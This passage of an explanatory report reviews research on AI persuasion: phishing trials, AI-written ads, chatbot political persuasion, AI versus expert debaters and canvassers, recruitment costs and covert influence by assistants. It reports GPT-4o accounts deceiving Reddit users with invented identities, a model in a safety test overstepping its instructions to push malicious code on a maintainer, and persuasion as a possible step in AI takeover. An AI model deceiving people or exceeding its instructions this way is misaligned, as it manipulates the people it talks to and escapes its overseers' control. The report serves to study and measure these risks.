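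- If they click only on the one they prefer but 120 of them prefer the human version, the AI version gets 40 fewer clicks, although it still wins the overall vote by 6,300 to 3,700.

All three cases produce the same forced-choice preference of 63%.

### Phishing emails

Phishing emails are made to look like they come from a trusted sender so that people will click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their staff as training, which lets researchers observe real responses to a deceptive message.

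Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 such emails, sent to 19,341 employees of an American university in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People clicked on 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62% to the security team. In campaigns that asked for login details, 2.99% of recipients gave them. A click is evidently a much weaker outcome than handing over a password, so a trial that counts only clicks will overstate how many people an attacker could rob.

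Researchers have also coded phishing emails by principle, with conflicting results for authority. Hydari and colleagues summarise a trial with 2,624 students, apparently one that Wright and colleagues published in 2014. Liking, scarcity, social proof and reciprocity raised the response rate, but authority lowered it. In a 2018 study of employees by Williams and colleagues, authority increased clicks, possibly because employees are used to acting on instructions from above, whereas students may find an official demand out of place. A test that counted appeals to authority as persuasive would have been wrong about the students.

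*A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes similar disagreements. One study found commitment, liking, authority and scarcity the most effective techniques. Another found that the combination of authority and scarcity was the most likely to arouse suspicion, in both genuine and fraudulent emails. The studies used different emails and participants, and some measured clicks while others measured opinions, so averaging their results would be unwise.

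In a small trial, fully automated AI phishing emails had four and a half times the click rate of generic ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) divided 101 participants among four kinds of email. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. Emails that human experts tailored to the recipient reached 54%, as did the fully automated AI emails, and AI emails with some human help reached 56%.

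With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 73%. The gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to be chance, but AI could be considerably better or worse than the experts. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

The trial did not separate the effects of Cialdini's principles, but participants did mention personalisation. About 40% of those who received AI emails said it had increased their trust, compared with about 20% for the experts' emails and none for the generic ones. An email that refers to the recipient's work may succeed without appealing to authority or scarcity, so evaluators who count these appeals could rate it as harmless.

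The experts' emails would also cost far more than the AI's to produce for a large audience. If using AI means a criminal can afford to write to a hundred times as many people, the number of victims can rise a hundredfold even though the AI is no more persuasive than the expert it replaced. Scores based on the text of a message would not measure that increase in victims.

### What a preference leaves out

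Outside an experiment like the Xphone one, most people who see an advertisement do nothing. Even on Facebook, which had the highest click-through rate of the randomised trials, about 97% of appearances led to no click. Making people like an advertisement more matters only if it leads some of them to act who otherwise wouldn't have.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* tested the same AI-written advertisements in a survey and on real users in Britain. Some versions addressed everyone, while others were tailored to women, men, young adults or people over 55. In the survey, 41.8% of women said the general version appealed to them most, far more than chose any other. On Meta's platforms, 21% of the women shown the general version liked, shared or otherwise responded to it, the lowest rate of the five versions tested. A picture with no text got 26%. The differences on Meta's platforms could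 be due to chance, but the version women clearly preferred in the survey showed no advantage there.

Older people's guesses about one another were less accurate. They thought their peers would like the version written in a style aimed at their age group, but on Meta it got a response from 14% of the older people it reached, compared with 19% for the general version.

Unlike in a survey, Meta's delivery algorithm decides who sees an advertisement. The researchers ran the advertisements without choosing an audience. When they used only a picture, 14% of the people reached were over 55. Adding text in a style aimed at older people cut that share to 8%. Text aimed at women reduced the share of men from 63% to 54%. A message can therefore be persuasive to a group that rarely sees it, and a difference in clicks between two messages may partly reflect who saw each one.

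A choice between two advertisements for the same phone also leaves out competing products. In the Qubit tests, some of a shop's extra revenue may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought from its rivals. If every shop said its stock was low, these gains could largely cancel out, and customers might spend no more in total.

People also face repeated attempts to persuade them. The university employees received about ten phishing emails each. If everyone had the same 12.47% chance of clicking each time, about 74% would click at least once. The true figure is probably lower because the same people tend to click repeatedly. Of those who had clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of the others.

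Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this difference to lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking once raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, even though everyone who clicked immediately saw a training page. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar persuasion cues, so seeing a tactic before did not reliably protect people from it.

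Readers' preferences are least useful when harm falls on a few people. A fraudulent email might seem absurd to 99% of readers but get bank details from the other 1%. Almost all readers might choose a better-written email as more convincing, even though it gets details from only 0.2%. If each were sent to a million people, the first would have 10,000 victims and the second 2,000.

Simulated phishing offers a practical way to test the fourth premise. Researchers could first score several models on their use of the principles, then have each model write simulated phishing emails for an organisation that already sends them as training, and randomly assign which model's emails each employee receives. If emails from higher-scoring models did not collect more passwords, the score would have failed for one of the harms it is meant to predict.

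## Conversation, repeated contact and people's attention

Phishing emails and advertisements have to succeed in a single message. A chatbot can answer objections, start with a small request and return to the subject the next day, so tests of single messages may underestimate a model's influence in actual use. These tests may also overestimate its influence, because researchers pay participants to read things that most people would scroll past.

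### What a conversation adds

In the Levers experiments on political opinion in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinions further than the written argument did, by 2.94 points out of 100 with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that reading moved opinions by about 7 points and conversation by about 10, so a test that used only single messages would have missed around 30% of the models' persuasive effect.

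Participants could leave the conversation after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. They therefore usually read more than 200 words, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra text. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Conversations with recent models also move people more than real campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 30–60 second campaign video added 13.5 percentage points to support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition, while conversations with four models added an average of 20.3. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had found no advantage over videos when they tested older Claude models in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbot's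 effect didn't last longer either. After five weeks, 57% of it remained on their main scale, compared with 56% for a video of a teacher talking about his students.

People's views of election candidates can be harder to change. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris two months before the 2024 election. This was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

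### AI against trained human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison between AI and people. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on information.

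| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
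| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All the groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Coaching improved their results by about one point, which could be due to chance. Even the best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

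The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

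This result suggests that the AI made more arguments than the debaters but didn't choose much better ones. Quantity may not help every model, since instructions to use information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the comparison with campaign videos. A company selling a chatbot has no reason to slow it down to human speed, so the unrestricted result is the better guide to what users would encounter. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

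### Donations and what remained months later

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others first talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was told to explain with concrete facts what a donation would achieve.

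Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

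The sums were tiny, and the participants had only just received the money. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real decisions to donate. The canvassers also had to type, and might have done better in person. Still, the experiment measured how much money people gave up, which neither a rating nor a choice between two advertisements does.

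Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

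A single conversation can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months. Whether this matters in practice depends partly on whether the chatbot talks to the same person again.

### Small requests and longer relationships

A chatbot could easily test the commitment principle, which takes two steps and so can't be tested with a single advertisement. It might ask a random half of its users to name a cause they care about, then ask all its users to donate a week later.

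The donation experiment only hints at how such a test would turn out. Afterwards, participants rated how much their partner had used each of seven approaches, including "commitment escalation", or building up from small commitments to larger ones. They rated Claude 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on commitment escalation. The only larger gap was 15.0 points, for helping people plan how they would act.

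These ratings do not show that small commitments caused the donations. Claude had instructions to talk about what donations achieve, yet participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven approaches. People who have just been persuaded may remember everything about the conversation more favourably. Claude also chose when to use each approach, as the model did with the manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's experiments.

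A relationship that lasts for weeks could add trust, which these experiments between strangers did not measure. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow attached to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Both points are reasonable grounds for concern, but they are not measurements of how a lasting relationship with a chatbot affects persuasion.

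Having more information about a person seems to help models persuade them, but less than many people fear. In the Levers experiments, giving models information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for their views, raised persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points. However, an assistant with a year of someone's messages has far more information, including when the person is lonely or short of money.

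Repetition could matter even without trust or personal knowledge. Suppose a monthly conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points each time, and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. After several months, the total shift would be 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. This assumes that the effects add up, which they might not if people get bored, near the end of the scale or start to resent the subject.

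### The cost of getting people to listen

All these experiments begin after someone has agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that most research on AI has studied only the second step. To measure the first step, they tried to recruit Americans for political conversations with a chatbot and recorded the cost.

| How the voter is reached | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
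|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment offered | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube, with no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot estimates are based on an assumed lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation, so persuading one additional voter takes 20 conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

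The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues reduced their estimate of the video's effect but not the chatbot's. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where nobody has asked viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduced the video's lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05.

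With their other assumptions unchanged, the cost of persuading a voter by video is $1 divided by the share of the video's effect that survives outside a survey. That is $100 if 1% survives, and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. The video is cheaper than every version of the chatbot if it keeps slightly more than 2% of its effect. A chatbot conversation probably loses less of its effect outside a survey, since someone who types replies is paying attention. But if it also kept only 14%, persuading a voter would cost roughly $340 to $530.

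The price of the video matters just as much. Chen and colleagues used $50 per thousand views, based on what campaign professionals told them about the 2024 election. Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 would put the cost per voter at $5 to $16, even if only 1% of the effect remained. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising, although newer and more persuasive models would make the comparison more favorable to the chatbot.

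Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would produce only 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would produce about 21,000 votes even at the 1% rate.

### From willing listeners to a whole population

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people had a real exchange with an AI about politics when offered a dollar. The numbers come from one of these recruitment attempts, in which Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement reached 8,253 people on Meta's platforms. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two.

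The uptake was therefore 0.9%, or 1.2% if one message is enough to count. Many of the other 99% may have scrolled past without reading the offer, and some may have distrusted a stranger promising money, so they were not necessarily refusing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure measures how well one advertisement recruited people, which a campaign would need to know, but it is a poor measure of how willing people are in general to talk to AI.

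Uptake can be combined with the experimental results to estimate how far a campaign would move a whole population:

average shift = uptake × immediate effect × persistence

The information prompt in the Levers experiments moved people by 10.6 points. If 0.9% of people had a conversation with that effect and 40% of it remained after a month, the average shift across everyone would be 0.009 × 10.6 × 0.4, or about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. With the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters instead, it would be about 0.014 points.

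The calculation assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants. After comparing transcripts, Chen and colleagues suspected that the paid participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage. If so, even 0.04 would be too high.

A small average effect can still decide a close election. If 0.9% of a million voters talked to a chatbot and 5% of those changed their vote, that would be about 450 votes. But a campaign would have to find those people without its opponents doing the same, and it could probably win more votes by spending the same money in other ways.

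### Whether the influence has appeared outside experiments

Three writers argued in late 2026 that AI had not influenced people in the real world as much as it had in experiments. Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, thinks persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is much harder. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at influencing people in general. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings.

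Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes this argument using the November 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If those advertisements had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

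The election result is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also went on advertisements made with the help of AI, which differ from the long conversations in the experiments. And a shift of 0.04 points would be too small to detect given a polling error of four points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey experiment would need about six million people in each of two groups to detect that shift reliably.

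CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates using AI to exchange text messages with voters, among them Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI." These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 or 4 of every thousand voters targeted. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people who work in political texting expect AI to transform it, while others consider such texts an annoyance that AI won't improve.

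Tadepalli also cites evidence from foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign had spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fits the view that getting people's attention is the main obstacle. However, OpenAI could report only the operations it had found, and the report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

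### Influence that people do not notice

Covert or gradual influence might leave little trace in polls or investigations. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The user never agreed to discuss politics and may not remember the remark. An operator could also spread such remarks over months so no single conversation looked suspicious.

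This is a fair reason not to treat silence as proof of safety. But the same argument could be made if there were no covert influence, so it needs support from actual cases.

The clearest documented case is an experiment that researchers from Zurich ran on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. According to Linch, accounts run by GPT-4o were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's real users. They achieved this partly by lying, with one account claiming to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

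The case shows that AI persuaders can work unnoticed among ordinary people and that the model readily deceived them. It is much weaker evidence about people who aren't looking for a debate. Users of r/ChangeMyView post their opinions to invite counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to get their attention first.

Other evidence documents attempts at influence but not their effect. Tadepalli cites the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that they persuaded anyone. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to recruit. During the institute's own testing, a model working on a cybersecurity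 challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute says that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

That last incident also shows a weakness in judging danger by the average shift in a population, because an attacker may only need to persuade one maintainer to accept one piece of code. Linch, the Forethought writer who doubts AI's present influence, argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that much stronger persuasion could become a key step in an AI takeover. The lack of a visible effect on elections is weak evidence against that risk.

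### Assistants that people already use

A campaign has to find listeners, but the company behind a popular assistant already has them, so the next table varies the funnel. The first two rows use measured rates of uptake. The rates in the other rows are invented to show what would happen if an assistant that people used every day promoted a political cause.

| Situation | Uptake | Immediate effect | Persistence | Average shift |
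|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement offering $1 for a conversation | 0.9% | 10.6 points | 40% | 0.04 points |
| AI text messages from a campaign | 1.7% | 10.6 points | 40% | 0.07 points |
| Assistant used by a tenth of people argues openly | 10% | 10.6 points | 40% | 0.4 points |
| Assistant used by half of people argues openly | 50% | 10.6 points | 40% | 2.1 points |
| Assistant used by half of people drops occasional hints | 50% | 1 point | 40% | 0.2 points |
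| The same hints, repeated often enough not to fade | 50% | 1 point | 100% | 0.5 points |

The rows with open argument are probably unrealistic, because users who asked for a recipe and got an argument about immigration would complain or switch to another assistant. Hints are more plausible, and even if they had less than a tenth of the effect of a full conversation, an assistant used by half the population would shift average opinion five times as much as the advertisement did. If repetition kept the effect from fading, the shift would be more than twelve times as large.

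Differences between models matter much less in this calculation than differences in uptake. A model that was 20% more persuasive would raise the advertisement's result from 0.038 points to 0.046, while increasing uptake from 0.9% to 50% would multiply it by more than fifty. A persuasion benchmark estimates only the immediate effect, so it would miss the difference in uptake.

Who controls the assistant also matters. An outside campaign can't normally make someone else's assistant drop hints, but the assistant's developer could, and so could an attacker who gained access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that supply persuasive models could gain power because they decide which positions a model will argue for. This would be true even if every campaign had equal access to the best model.

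Developers are also in the best position to look for gradual influence. They could randomly assign users to the old or new version of an assistant, then survey both groups months later on subjects the assistant was never supposed to promote. If the survey answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 9,800 people per group would be enough to detect a 1-point difference reliably. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many, but outside researchers would need its cooperation to assign the versions at random.
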